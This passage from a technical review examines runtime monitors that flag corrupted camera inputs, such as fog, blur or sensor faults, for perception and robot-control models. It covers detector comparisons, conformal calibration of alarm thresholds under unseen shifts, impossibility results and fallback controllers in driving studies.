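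A monitor using DINOv2 missed 83% of the light fog, compared with 36% for one using Grounding DINO. An engineer without any foggy images could have picked the worse encoder. Keser and colleagues knew which to prefer because they had tested both, and they used the results on the shifted data to choose which versions to show in their main tables. An earlier version of the paper also describes setting the alarm threshold with a few shifted images. The error rates in the table don't depend on that threshold, but a monitor calibrated this way would no longer be fitted only on clean data.

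Real bad-weather photographs may differ from Cityscapes in camera and location as well as weather. The earlier version therefore adds clear-weather photographs from the same source to both the fitting data and the clean test data, so that a monitor could gain little by recognising the source.

Keser and colleagues compared their monitors with seven established scores computed from a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Grounding DINO with a flow separated images with dense synthetic fog from clear ones with an AUROC of 1.00. GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients, reached 0.98, but the network's entropy reached only 0.64 and ODIN 0.59. These AUROCs do not measure how well the scores find wrong outputs.

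More pretraining data did not always help. When both used a ResNet-50 architecture and a flow, CLIP features had an AUROC of 0.86 on dense fog, while features from a network trained only on ImageNet had 0.93. CLIP did better on unfamiliar objects. Much of Grounding DINO's advantage may therefore come from its particular training and architecture rather than from something foundation models share.

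### Did the flagged frames contain more errors?

Keser and colleagues tested this on street scenes from India. They ranked the images by the probability the Grounding DINO monitor assigned them, removed the least probable ones, and measured how accurately three networks trained on Cityscapes labelled the rest. Accuracy here is intersection-over-union averaged over object classes.

| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
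|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| Most probable 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| Most probable 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| Most probable 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

All three networks made more errors on images with high scores, even though the monitor had no access to any of the networks. But the effect is modest. Discarding the highest-scoring three-quarters of the images raised the first network's accuracy by 5.8 points. If the metric were a simple average over images, that network would have been nearly as accurate on the discarded images (about 42%) as on those kept (49%). On a second metric, average accuracy per class, reducing the share of images kept from 50% to 25% brought no gain for two of the three networks.

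Keser and colleagues did not repeat the test with the networks' own entropy as the filter. Entropy was poor at recognising fog, but it might be better at identifying badly labelled images, and it takes very little computation. The test also used images from a different country rather than corrupted images, so it doesn't show whether the monitor would find the foggy images on which a network fails.

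### What shifted examples add

*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) compared a score fitted only on clean data with a classifier given examples of the test alterations. The experiment used OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks, with 500 normal starting situations and 1,400 altered ones. The alterations covered seven categories: background, camera view, lighting, image noise, object layout, the robot's starting position and the wording of the instruction. Both detectors used averaged features of the first image and the instruction, before the robot moved.

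The classifier separated altered from normal situations with an AUROC of 0.945. A nearest-neighbour score fitted on 450 normal situations reached 0.818 on the same inputs.

Zhu and colleagues held out one whole task at a time, so the classifier had no examples from the test task but did have examples of all seven categories of change from the other nine tasks. Its 0.945 therefore measures how well it detects known kinds of change in a new task, whereas every change was new to the nearest-neighbour score. Leaving out one category at a time would show how much of the classifier's lead remains on an unknown kind of change, and the lead could disappear.

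The gap of 0.127 reflects a difference in feature weighting as well as the extra examples. Zhu and colleagues gave text a much lower weight in the classifier's features, a setting they fixed during development, but left the nearest-neighbour features unweighted. A clean-only score might have exceeded 0.818 with better-scaled features.

### Changes the features do not register

Every score in this section is computed only from some set of features φ(*x*) of the image *x*. If a corruption *c* leaves those features unchanged, so that φ(*c*(*x*)) = φ(*x*), the clean and corrupted images get the same score, however good the density model is.

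In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu and colleagues' classifier detected 18 of 200 reworded instructions (9%) from image features alone, not much more than its false-alarm rate of 6%. With the text features added, it detected 170. The image-only classifier missed most of the rewordings, even though it had examples of them, because the image features barely reflected the change.

A similar gap can open within the image. Wang (2026), in *Robust Generalized Category Discovery*, needed to spot corrupted images in an unlabelled collection, so that they would have less influence early in the training of a classifier. He built a sensor that measures fine detail. It applies the Laplacian, a filter that responds to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and takes the variance *v* of the result over the image. It then compares this with clean images:

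*z* = (log *v* − median) / MAD,

where the median and the MAD, a measure of spread, come from the clean images' values of log *v*. An image loses half its weight when *z* reaches 3 in either direction. Like the sharpness measure in the surgical study, *v* falls with blur and rises with most kinds of noise, so the sensor can detect both without having been fitted on either.

Wang notes that the sensor misses changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. Brightening an image by adding the same amount to every pixel preserves the differences between neighbours, so *v* does not change unless some pixels reach pure white. Halving the contrast halves every difference and divides *v* by four, but clean images vary so much in texture that a drop of this size may look normal. A very strong loss of contrast should still be detectable. Corruptions can also cancel each other out, since a blurred image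 with added noise may have an ordinary amount of fine detail.

Wang covered these gaps with a separate detector. It computes six statistics for each image (noise level, two measures of sharpness, contrast, saturation and brightness) and measures the image's Mahalanobis distance from the clean images. He tested it on collections in which a quarter of the images had a corruption at the highest severity. On bird photographs, every image it flagged in the Gaussian noise and lowered contrast tests was corrupted. In the other tests, 83% of the flagged images were corrupted for brightness, 65% for frost and 61% for spatter. The detector flagged fewer images than were corrupted, so it found less than half of the spattered ones. Blotches on part of an image may have been harder to find because all six statistics describe the image as a whole.

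Adding statistics works well for gaps the developer knows about, but it does not help with unforeseen corruptions. Choosing statistics to match a list of known corruptions is also a mild form of tuning on those corruptions.

Foundation models have gaps that are harder to list, because training shapes their features. Wang points out that DINO's pretraining includes changes of brightness and contrast, and that the network learns to produce similar features for differently altered copies of an image. This helps with recognising objects in poor light, but it makes poor light itself harder for a monitor to detect. It might also help explain why DINO and DINOv2 missed so much light fog and lens flare in the driving test, though Keser and colleagues did not examine this. However, in Wang's test with strong Gaussian noise, the nearest neighbour of every noisy image of an unfamiliar class was another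 noisy image, so the noise had moved the features a long way.

The features can also contain information that the score does not use. With the same Grounding DINO features, an average cosine similarity missed 83% of street scenes with synthetic objects pasted in, a Gaussian mixture missed 58%, and a flow missed 2%. Averaging the similarities is equivalent to comparing an image with one typical direction. If clean images form several separate groups, an unusual image between the groups can be closer to that direction than a normal image is.

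The danger of such a gap depends on whether the base model shares it. If the monitor reads a complete hidden layer of the base model, and everything after that layer depends on it alone, then a corruption that leaves the layer unchanged also leaves the output unchanged, so missing it does no harm. A monitor with a separate encoder lacks this protection, because a corruption that the encoder learned to ignore may still make the base model's output wrong. Keser and colleagues nevertheless present independence from the base model as an advantage, since manufacturers may not give access to a network's internals. Averaging the features over the image, as Zhu and colleagues do, loses part of this protection even when the features come from the base model.

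### Alarms on harmless changes

The opposite error, a false alarm, happens when a change shifts the features but the output stays correct. Distance scores are especially prone to this when the clean data come from a narrow range of conditions. Suppose an engineer records all the clean images around noon, and their average brightness has a standard deviation of only 2 units on a scale of 0 to 255. Evening images that are 20 units darker are then ten standard deviations from the mean, and the monitor raises an alarm even if the base model still labels every image correctly.

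The Indian street scenes are a real example. In the earlier version of their paper, Keser and colleagues report that a monitor using Grounding DINO and a flow had a miss rate of 0%, rounded, at the threshold that passes 95% of clean images. The monitor would therefore flag practically every image from India. It detects unfamiliar streets almost perfectly, but a car with this monitor would hardly ever be allowed to use its camera there, even though the networks labelled some scenes much better than others. The ranking within the Indian images still carried some information about errors, which the threshold set on clean images discards.

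In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu and colleagues let the robot-control model OpenVLA carry out all 1,400 altered attempts. It succeeded in 751 and failed in 649, so a perfect detector of altered situations would catch every failure but also raise 751 false alarms. Failure rates ranged from 27.5% when the layout changed to 77.5% when the camera view changed, so even a detector that correctly identified the type of change would often be wrong about the outcome.

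At its normal threshold, the classifier flagged 604 of the 649 failures and 580 of the 751 successes among altered attempts, a miss rate of 7% and a false-alarm rate of 77%. These rates add up to 84%, and they would add up to 100% if the alarms were unrelated to failure. Much of the relationship may come from differences between categories, since the classifier flagged every attempt with a changed camera view, where failures were common, but only 61% of those with a changed layout, where failures were rare.

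Fitting the monitor on a wider range of clean data can reduce such alarms. If the fitting set included evening images, for example, the monitor would no longer flag dusk as abnormal. But it may then also accept similar dark, low-contrast images caused by a dirty lens. The engineer therefore has to test the base model in each condition to decide whether it performs well enough for that condition to count as clean.

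Zhu and colleagues treat detecting a change as only the first step. When the classifier reports an altered situation, a second model estimates the risk of failure from the robot's movements and OpenVLA's internal features. Tested on all the altered attempts, the second model ranked failures above successes with an AUROC of 0.850 after 60 actions. However, the classifier reported no change in 45 of the failures, so in use the second model would never have assessed them. By 60 actions, the second model had also raised at least one alarm in 381 of the 751 successful attempts. Its training data included failed attempts from all seven categories, so it is not a clean-only monitor, and its performance on a new category is unknown.

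## Does an alarm threshold keep its error rates on an unseen corruption?

An alarm threshold generally does not keep its error rates on an unseen corruption. It can miss far more failures or raise far more false alarms, even if the monitor ranks failures above correct outputs as well as before. Statistical methods can guarantee a miss rate only with some knowledge of the new corruption, and impossibility results show that no method can guarantee one without any such knowledge.

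### How a threshold drifts

Suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed with mean 2 for failures and mean 0 for correct outputs, and standard deviation 1 for both. A threshold of 0.72 misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm on 24% of correct outputs. An unseen corruption then lowers or raises both means by 1.

| Condition | Mean score of failures | Mean score of correct outputs | AUROC | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
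|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 2 | 0 | 0.92 | 10% | 24% |
| Unseen, scores fall | 1 | −1 | 0.92 | 39% | 4% |
| Unseen, scores rise | 3 | 1 | 0.92 | 1% | 61% |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays at 0.92 throughout. If a paper reported only AUROC, readers could not tell that the miss rate had nearly quadrupled. Moving the threshold to −0.28 would restore both original rates in the second row, but the engineer would have to know that the scores had fallen by 1.

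The average score may not reveal a fall in scores. If 10% of outputs fail in the known conditions, the average is 0.2. If the corruption lowers the scores by 1 and raises the failure rate to 60%, the average is still 0.2, although the scores are more spread out. Labelled failures from the new corruption would reveal the fall, but the corruption would then no longer be unseen.

### Conformal calibration

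Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s, usually puts a range around a prediction so that the range contains the true value with a chosen probability. The same method can set an alarm threshold with a guaranteed miss rate:

1. Collect *n* failures that played no part in fitting or tuning, and compute the monitor's score for each.
2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate α, and let *k* be α(*n* + 1), rounded down.
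3. Set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score, and raise an alarm for any new score at or above it.

With 99 failures and a target of 10%, *k* is 10. The guarantee assumes that the 99 old failures and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new failure is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and the monitor misses it only if its score is among the lowest ten. If no two scores are tied, the miss rate is at most α and above α − 1/(*n* + 1). *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives the matching result for prediction ranges.

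The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the score distribution, and even for a useless score, which produces many false alarms. But with fewer than nine failures, *k* is 0 for a 10% target, and the monitor has to raise an alarm every time.

The 10% is also an average over possible calibration sets and over all kinds of failure. With 99 failures in the calibration set, the true miss rate of any one threshold typically differs from 10% by about three percentage points. A monitor can also meet its overall target and still miss half the failures at the mildest severity, as happened in the surgical study before it used separate thresholds. Correlated frames from the same drive violate exchangeability, so the engineer should take only one score per drive.

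An unseen corruption breaks exchangeability because the new failure's score comes from a different distribution. In the example above, a failure under the new corruption falls in the lowest tenth of the calibration scores 39% of the time. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) calibrated ranges to contain 95% of the true values on nine regression datasets, then broke exchangeability by changing how often different inputs occurred in the test data. Even small changes often took coverage, the share of true values inside the range, below 95%, sometimes by a wide margin.

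### A bound on the damage

Barber and colleagues bounded how far coverage can fall when the data are not exchangeable. Their bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

For a monitor, let *Z* be the list of *n* calibration failures followed by the new failure, and let *Z*(*i*) be the same list with the new failure and the *i*-th one swapped. The engineer gives each calibration failure a fixed weight *w*(*i*) between 0 and 1, and ordinary calibration sets them all to 1. The miss rate can then exceed α by at most

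Σ *w*(*i*) *d*(*Z*, *Z*(*i*)) / (1 + Σ *w*(*i*)),

where *d* is the total variation distance. If the data are exchangeable, every swap leaves the distribution unchanged and the bound is zero. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a bound of this kind by making the swaps one at a time and using the fact that computing scores from data cannot increase the distance. The bound therefore also holds with the scores in place of the images, where it is often much tighter.

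For independent failures, each distance in the sum is at most 2*D* − *D*², where *D* is the distance between the distributions of one old failure and one new one. In the example, *D* is 0.38 for the scores, so the miss rate could rise by up to 62 points, to 72%. If the threshold is set on separate data, the limit is lower, because no event changes in probability by more than *D*. The miss rate is then at most 10% + 38% = 48%. The actual miss rate is 39%, but even a limit of 48% would be too high for most safety purposes.

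An engineer needs *D* to calculate that limit, and needs failures from the new corruption to measure *D*. The distance between the images themselves is easier to guess, but clear and foggy images hardly overlap, so this distance is close to 1 and the bound allows any miss rate. Barber and colleagues accept that their result is meaningless when the bound is very large, and that nobody can tell in advance, without further assumptions, whether a shift will lower or raise coverage.

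The weights help when conditions change gradually. On records of Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long period, while that of a weighted version stayed close to it. Such methods can favour recent data because the true value arrives soon after each prediction, whereas a car in use gets no such labels. Setting all the weights to zero makes the bound zero, but the monitor then has to raise an alarm on every input.

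### Reweighting the calibration data

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the full guarantee for one kind of change. Under covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. Their method needs the density ratio

*w*(*x*) = (density of *x* in the new conditions) / (density of *x* in the calibration data).

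A calibration failure *x*(*i*) counts in proportion to its ratio. Its share is

*w*(*x*(*i*)) / (Σ *w*(*x*(*j*)) + *w*(*x*)),

where *x* is the new input, whose own share has *w*(*x*) on top. The threshold is the highest value for which the shares of the calibration failures below it, plus the share of the new input, add up to no more than α.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with a target coverage of 90%. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal ranges covered 90.2% of the true values without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting by the true density ratio brought coverage back to 90.8%, and weighting by estimated ratios gave a similar 91.0%. The estimates came from a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability *p* of being new, the estimated ratio is proportional to *p*/(1 − *p*).

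An engineer could use unlabelled images from the new corruption to do the same for a monitor. If the probability of failure for a given image has not changed, the density ratio among failures is proportional to the ratio among all images, and the constant cancels out of the shares. But those images would be calibration data, so the corruption would not be strictly unseen.

Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size, which is usually estimated as (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*². If 9 of 99 calibration failures happened in mist and get a weight of 10, while the other 90 get 0.1, the 99 failures provide about as much information as 11 equally weighted ones.

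The greater difficulty is that a new corruption may produce images unlike any in the calibration data. The density ratio is then infinite, and no weighting of clear frames can represent foggy ones. Even in the aerofoil experiment, with only five input variables, one kind of classifier sometimes assigned a probability of 1 to an input being new, and the researchers had to cap its probabilities at 0.99.

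Using a few features instead of whole images makes the ratio easier to estimate, but reweighting assumes that the relation between those features and failure stays the same, which may not hold. The assumption fails in the threshold example if the only feature is the monitor's score. With equal numbers of failures and correct outputs, an output with a score of 0 has a 12% chance of being wrong in the known conditions and a 50% chance under the corruption that lowers the scores.

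### Planning for the worst case

The method of Cauchois and colleagues needs no data from the new conditions, but it does need a limit on how far they can differ from the calibration conditions. It considers every score distribution within a chosen distance ρ of the calibration distribution and sets the threshold for the worst of them. If a threshold catches a share β of the calibration failures, *g*(β) is the smallest share it could catch under any of these distributions. The engineer chooses β so that *g*(β) is at least 1 − α.

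The result depends heavily on how the distance is defined. For total variation with a limit *r*, *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on planning safe robot movements, gives

*g*(β) = max(0, β − *r*).

To keep the miss rate at 10% with *r* = 0.05, the threshold may miss only 5% of the calibration failures. In the example, this raises the false-alarm rate in known conditions from 24% to 36% and protects only against a drop of about 0.13 in the failure scores. Once *r* reaches 0.10, the monitor has to raise an alarm on every input, and the corruption in the example has a distance of 0.38, which is above that limit.

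The chi-squared divergence, one of the distances that Cauchois and colleagues use, penalises large changes in the relative frequency of any score. It gives

*g*(β) = max(0, β − √(2ρβ(1 − β))).

For the same corruption, ρ is 0.86, so the threshold must catch 99.5% of the calibration failures, which puts it at about −0.56. Under the new corruption, the monitor misses 6% of failures, well within the target. But it also raises false alarms on 71% of correct outputs in the known conditions, and the engineer has to accept that rate even if the new corruption never occurs.

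The calculation above used the true ρ, which an engineer would have to guess or estimate from past changes. Cauchois and colleagues describe their estimation method as heuristic. If the true shift is larger than assumed, the miss rate can exceed the target. A later paper, *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024), treats changes in the inputs separately from changes in the relation between inputs and answers, to be less cautious than a method that guards against every combination of the two.

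Each method replaces exchangeability with a different requirement:

| Method | What the engineer must know about the new corruption | When it stops being useful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal calibration | Its failures get the same range of scores as the calibration failures | The scores of failures shift |
| Bound of Barber and colleagues | A limit on the distance between old and new failures | The limit is large |
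| Reweighting (Tibshirani and colleagues) | The density ratio, and that the failure probability for a given input is unchanged | New inputs are unlike all calibration inputs |
| Worst case (Cauchois and colleagues) | A value of ρ at least as large as the true shift | ρ is so large that the monitor almost always raises an alarm |

### Why no monitor works against everything

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee to detect unfamiliar inputs better than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter. For example, suppose a detector flags 5% of clean images, and the camera is then used in a place where it sees only the kinds of images the detector doesn't flag. The distribution has changed, but the detector flags nothing, while one that flagged 5% of images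 at random would flag some.

An engineer might reasonably reply that a set of ordinary images is not a hazard, but that reply rests on an assumption about which distributions matter.

Suppose fog completely hides a pedestrian and the base model reports an empty road. The image is the same as one of an empty road in the same fog, so a monitor that receives only the image and the model's output must give both cases the same score. It will either miss the failure or raise a false alarm on the empty road. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information, such as data from a second sensor.

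In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) study a related question using probably approximately correct learning theory. In this theory, a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, gets close to the best possible error rate for every distribution in a permitted set. They prove that out-of-distribution detection is not learnable for several such sets, including some in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

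Suppose the dim images that a car meets could come either from dusk, which the base model handles well, or from a dirty lens, which makes it fail. The clean fitting data are the same in both cases, so any fitting procedure produces the same monitor, no matter how much clean data it uses. If that monitor flags dim images, it is wrong at dusk, and if it does not, it is wrong when the lens is dirty.

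These results rule out only a guarantee that covers every possible distribution. Fang and colleagues also identify conditions under which detection is learnable. The extended version of their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024), notes that some conditions behind the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning that lets the amount of data needed depend on the distribution.

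The theory also does not predict that a monitor will fail on fog, because real corruptions come from weather, optics and electronics, and nobody chooses them to exploit a monitor's weaknesses. The surgical monitor did much better than chance on each of six corruptions left out of its fitting data. However, this result only supports claims about corruptions similar to those tested, so applying it to a new corruption requires an argument that the new one is similar.

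### A monitor that triggers a fallback

A guaranteed miss rate is of little use if the system has nothing safe to do after an alarm. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) designs the monitor and the controller together. The controller uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and replans. It always keeps two plans, one that relies on the camera and one that reaches a safe state without it. Both begin with the same action, so if the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the system can still switch to the second.

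In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road without landing on it. One controller first kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and switched to one on the far side once it had found a safe way across. Another controller, which looked for a landing place only after the camera failed, came down on the road.

Sinha and colleagues calibrate the monitor on complete runs. From each run in which perception fails, they take the monitor's score at the first moment when the error exceeds a set limit. For a chosen tolerance δ and *m* calibration runs with a failure, the probability that the monitor gives no alarm by the first failure is at most

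δ + 1/(*m* + 1) + *D*,

where *D* is again a total variation distance, this time between failures in calibration and in use. The same expression limits the probability that the whole system becomes unsafe, provided that its other sensors stay accurate and a safe plan exists at the start.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position from camera images. The monitor used the reconstruction error of an autoencoder fitted on the same data. The fallback was to brake to a stop. They calibrated the threshold on 100 runs in varied weather and tested it on 900 more.

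The miss rate stayed within the bound at every tolerance, and there were almost no false alarms for total tolerances as low as 5%. With a tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have failed. The rest were stopped unnecessarily, and the system cannot resume normal operation after an alarm.

The network and the autoencoder were not trained on bad weather, but the threshold was calibrated on runs with the same mix of weather as the test runs, so *D* was zero. For a corruption missing from the calibration runs, *D* could be anything up to 1, and Sinha and colleagues say that it has no tight bound without further assumptions. The method is better suited to a known change of conditions, such as taking an aircraft trained on American runways to Europe. Resetting the threshold then takes a modest number of trial runs,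 since a total tolerance of 5% requires just over 19 runs with a perception failure.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes a system that uses no alarm. For each output of the perception model, the system estimates the set of true situations that could have produced it. If the model reports a car 30 metres ahead in fog, for example, the set might run from 20 to 40 metres. The controller then acts as if the riskiest situation in the set were real.

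They prove that this keeps the vehicle safe under several assumptions, the most important being that the set always contains the true situation (conformance). They could not derive such sets directly from the perception model, so they trained a neural network to predict them, using about 5,000 examples from three hours of simulated driving in 20 weather settings.

The test combined three road shapes, six weather conditions and three controllers, which made 54 scenarios. The vehicle had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. With perfect perception, it completed all 54 safely. With the learned perception models, it was safe only in the 9 clear-weather scenarios. In the other 45, which all had fog and rain, it left its lane or hit the car in front. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe and did no harm in the clear-weather scenarios. In the 33 recovered scenarios,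 the vehicle took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so the correction did not make it safe by slowing it drastically.

Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the 12 remaining scenarios and found that conformance had failed in each. They attribute this to learning the sets from data and expect any other data-driven method to have the same problem.

The proof requires conformance, meaning that the predicted set contains the true situation, at every step. This probably failed in many of the 33 recovered scenarios too. On data outside the training set, the predicted set contained the true situation 91.2% of the time. If errors were independent between steps, even a 50-step run would have only about a 1% chance of conforming throughout. Real errors come in clusters, so the actual chance is higher. The 33 recoveries are therefore better read as an experimental result than as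 a demonstration of the guarantee.

The choice of controller also mattered. Of the 12 scenarios that stayed unsafe, 9 used one steering method, 3 used another and none used the third, although all three had the same perception models and correction. Worse weather did not always produce more failures, since the second-worst setting had one and the third-worst had four.

One possible reason is that the proof also assumes that any action that is safe in a riskier situation is safe in a less risky one. This is reasonable for braking behind another car but harder to satisfy for steering, because a car at the left edge of its lane and a car at the right edge are equally close to leaving it but need to turn in opposite directions.

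## How do monitors in driving systems perform when the weather or the sensor changes?

Driving monitors can often detect changes in the weather or the camera, but they are less reliable at predicting whether those changes will cause the car to make a mistake. Many studies score only how well monitors detect the change. In a simulator study that scored the driving itself, a monitor fitted on normal driving predicted most failures. In another study, changes in a driving model's written explanations were a good sign of changes in its planned path under mild noise, but a much weaker one under strong noise or dense fog.

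### Noticing a change in the weather or the camera

A benchmark presented at AST 2026, a conference on automated software testing, compared nine detectors on simulated and real driving images. The detectors used distance scores, density scores, reconstruction scores or generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Three weather effects and four attacks were used to create unfamiliar inputs. Distance scores performed best and most consistently, followed closely by density scores. Results for reconstruction scores and adversarial networks varied more from one condition to the next.

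The benchmark counts every altered image as a positive, whether or not the driving model handles it correctly. Its ranking therefore helps in choosing a fog detector, but the order could change if monitors were scored on detecting driving errors, as it did when Guérin and colleagues compared monitors on both targets. The advantage of distance scores may also depend on the features, since a flow detected pasted-in objects much better than cosine similarity did in the test by Keser and colleagues.

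*On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems* (Huber, 2024) reports tests of several leading detectors on sensor degradation, dirty lenses, bad weather and motion blur. All of the detectors had weaknesses. Unexpectedly, altering a single pixel, as happens when an image sensor ages, could noticeably change their performance.

One possible reason is that scores such as the Mahalanobis distance give most weight to features that hardly vary among clean images. A tiny defect that shifts such a feature could therefore add a lot to the score, even if it doesn't affect the base model. Rain stops, but a faulty pixel stays in the same place in every frame, so a defect that raises the score will raise it on every later drive. An alarm threshold set when the camera was new will then no longer give the same error rates.

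Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) run two detectors side by side in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. One looks for unfamiliar objects in part of the image, using the uncertainty of a network that labels every pixel. The other looks for changes to the whole image, such as fog, using a nearest-neighbour score or a Gaussian mixture fitted on the training data. To test the detectors on both problems at once, they add artificial fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of unexpected obstacles on roads.

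This division doesn't cover camera problems that affect only part of the image. Mud on one corner of the lens, for example, is neither an unfamiliar object nor a change to the whole image. Schmidt and colleagues classify a few faulty pixels as a change in appearance, like fog, but their detector for such changes assumes that the whole image is affected.

They also define a corner case by the training data alone, as an input that would be extremely rare in that data. Foggy images stop being corner cases once the training data include fog, even if the model still fails on some of them.

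### Measuring how bad the damage is

A monitor that could measure how severe a corruption is would be more useful than one that only detected it, because the car could slow down in light fog and stop in dense fog. The *DRIVE-C* dataset, released in May 2026, tests this ability. It contains ten clean clips of about four seconds each, recorded in Michigan on two days, and 600 corrupted copies covering 12 corruption types at five severities. A formula converts the type and severity of each corruption into a health index between 0 and 1, and a baseline network estimates this index from the frames.

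The network's predictions had a correlation of only 0.34 with the true index. The correlation was strong for underexposure, 0.64 for rain, 0.29 for snow and slightly negative for sensor noise. There are only 50 clips per corruption, made from the same ten scenes, so the result for noise is indistinguishable from zero.

The average predictions reveal another problem. Clean clips had an average predicted health of 0.380, and four of the corruptions compare with that as follows:

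| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underexposure | 0.353 | 0.208 | 0.059 |
| Motion blur | 0.229 | 0.135 | 0.041 |
| Rain | 0.322 | 0.226 | 0.132 |
| Low light | 0.426 | 0.460 | 0.171 |

The network rated clips with moderately low light as healthier than clean ones, and barely perceptible motion blur as about as harmful as moderate rain. An alarm threshold of 0.30 would flag a typical clip with the mildest blur but not a typical clip with moderately low light. This can happen even when the correlation within each corruption is good, such as the 0.60 for low light.

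The network was probably trained on these types of corruption, since it also estimates the probability of each of the 12. The index depends only on the corruption, so even a perfect prediction would not show whether a perception model had made a mistake. The dataset has no labelled cars or pedestrians for checking a model's detections. But each damaged clip lines up exactly with its clean original, so a researcher could run a perception model on both and see where its output changes.

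### Does a larger change in the features mean a changed decision?

Distance monitors are based on the assumption that the further an image's features move, the more likely the model is to go wrong. In June 2026, Richards tested a version of this assumption with the image-and-text network CLIP in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*.

Richards wrote a list of hazardous phrases, such as "a cyclist in the lane", and a list of harmless ones, such as "a clear lane ahead". If *f*(*x*) stands for the features of image *x*, and *g*(*h*) and *g*(*n*) for those of a hazardous and a harmless phrase, the hazard score is

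Λ(*x*) = max *f*(*x*) · *g*(*h*) − max *f*(*x*) · *g*(*n*),

where each maximum runs over one list. A positive score means that the best-matching phrase is a hazardous one. Nothing in this test was fitted on corrupted images.

The experiment used 2,000 road photographs and seven corruptions at five severities. For each corrupted image, Richards measured how far the features had moved from those of the clean version, how much Λ had changed, and whether the verdict had flipped between hazardous and harmless.

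| Corruption | Rank correlation between feature movement and change in hazard score | Verdicts flipped | Hazardous to harmless | Harmless to hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Downsampling | 0.62 | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 0.59 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Low light | 0.55 | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Motion blur | 0.46 | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
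| Fog | 0.35 | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Occlusion | 0.27 | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |

The corruptions that moved the features furthest did not flip the most verdicts. JPEG compression moved the features a good deal but had a comparatively small effect on the hazard score, while motion blur and occlusion had large effects relative to how far they moved the features. A monitor that relied on feature movement alone would therefore raise too many alarms for compression and too few for motion blur.

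Most flips under motion blur removed a hazard verdict, whereas most under occlusion added a false one. The percentages are shares of all images, so they understate the proportion of hazard verdicts lost. For example, if half of the clean images counted as hazardous, motion blur removed about 40% of those verdicts.

Richards also derives a limit on how much the score can change:

|Λ(*x*) − Λ(*x*′)| ≤ *L* ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖,

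where *x*′ is the corrupted image and *L* is the distance between the features of the best-matching hazardous and harmless phrases. The derivation assumes that corruption doesn't change which phrases match best, but motion blur left the best hazardous phrase unchanged in only 31% of images. The limit still holds without that assumption if *L* is the largest distance between any hazardous phrase and any harmless one. Features that don't move at all therefore can't produce a flip. Beyond that, the limit says little, because Richards estimates *L* at 0.70 to 1.10, while the largest changes in the data correspond to a value of only about 0.05 to 0.07.

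The photographs had no hazard labels, so a flip means only that the verdict differs from the one on the clean image, and some flips may have corrected a mistake. The test also made distance monitors look better than they would in a car, because it measured movement from the clean version of the same image. A car can only compare an image with clean images of other scenes, and ordinary differences between scenes would obscure some of the movement that the corruption causes.

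### Warnings before the car leaves the road

In a closed-loop simulator, researchers can let the car drive until it fails and then check whether the monitor raised an alarm in time. SelfOracle, an early monitor for predicting such failures, takes only the camera images as input and uses the reconstruction error of an autoencoder fitted on normal driving.

In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) argue that such a monitor can raise false alarms or miss failures because it reacts differently from the driving model. It is also unlikely to detect a fault in the driving model itself, because the images still look normal.

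ThirdEye therefore uses information from inside the driving model, a network that turns each image into a steering angle between 25 degrees left and 25 degrees right. For an image *x* and steering angle *f*(*x*), it calculates how much a small change in each pixel would alter the angle:

*h*(*x*) = ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*.

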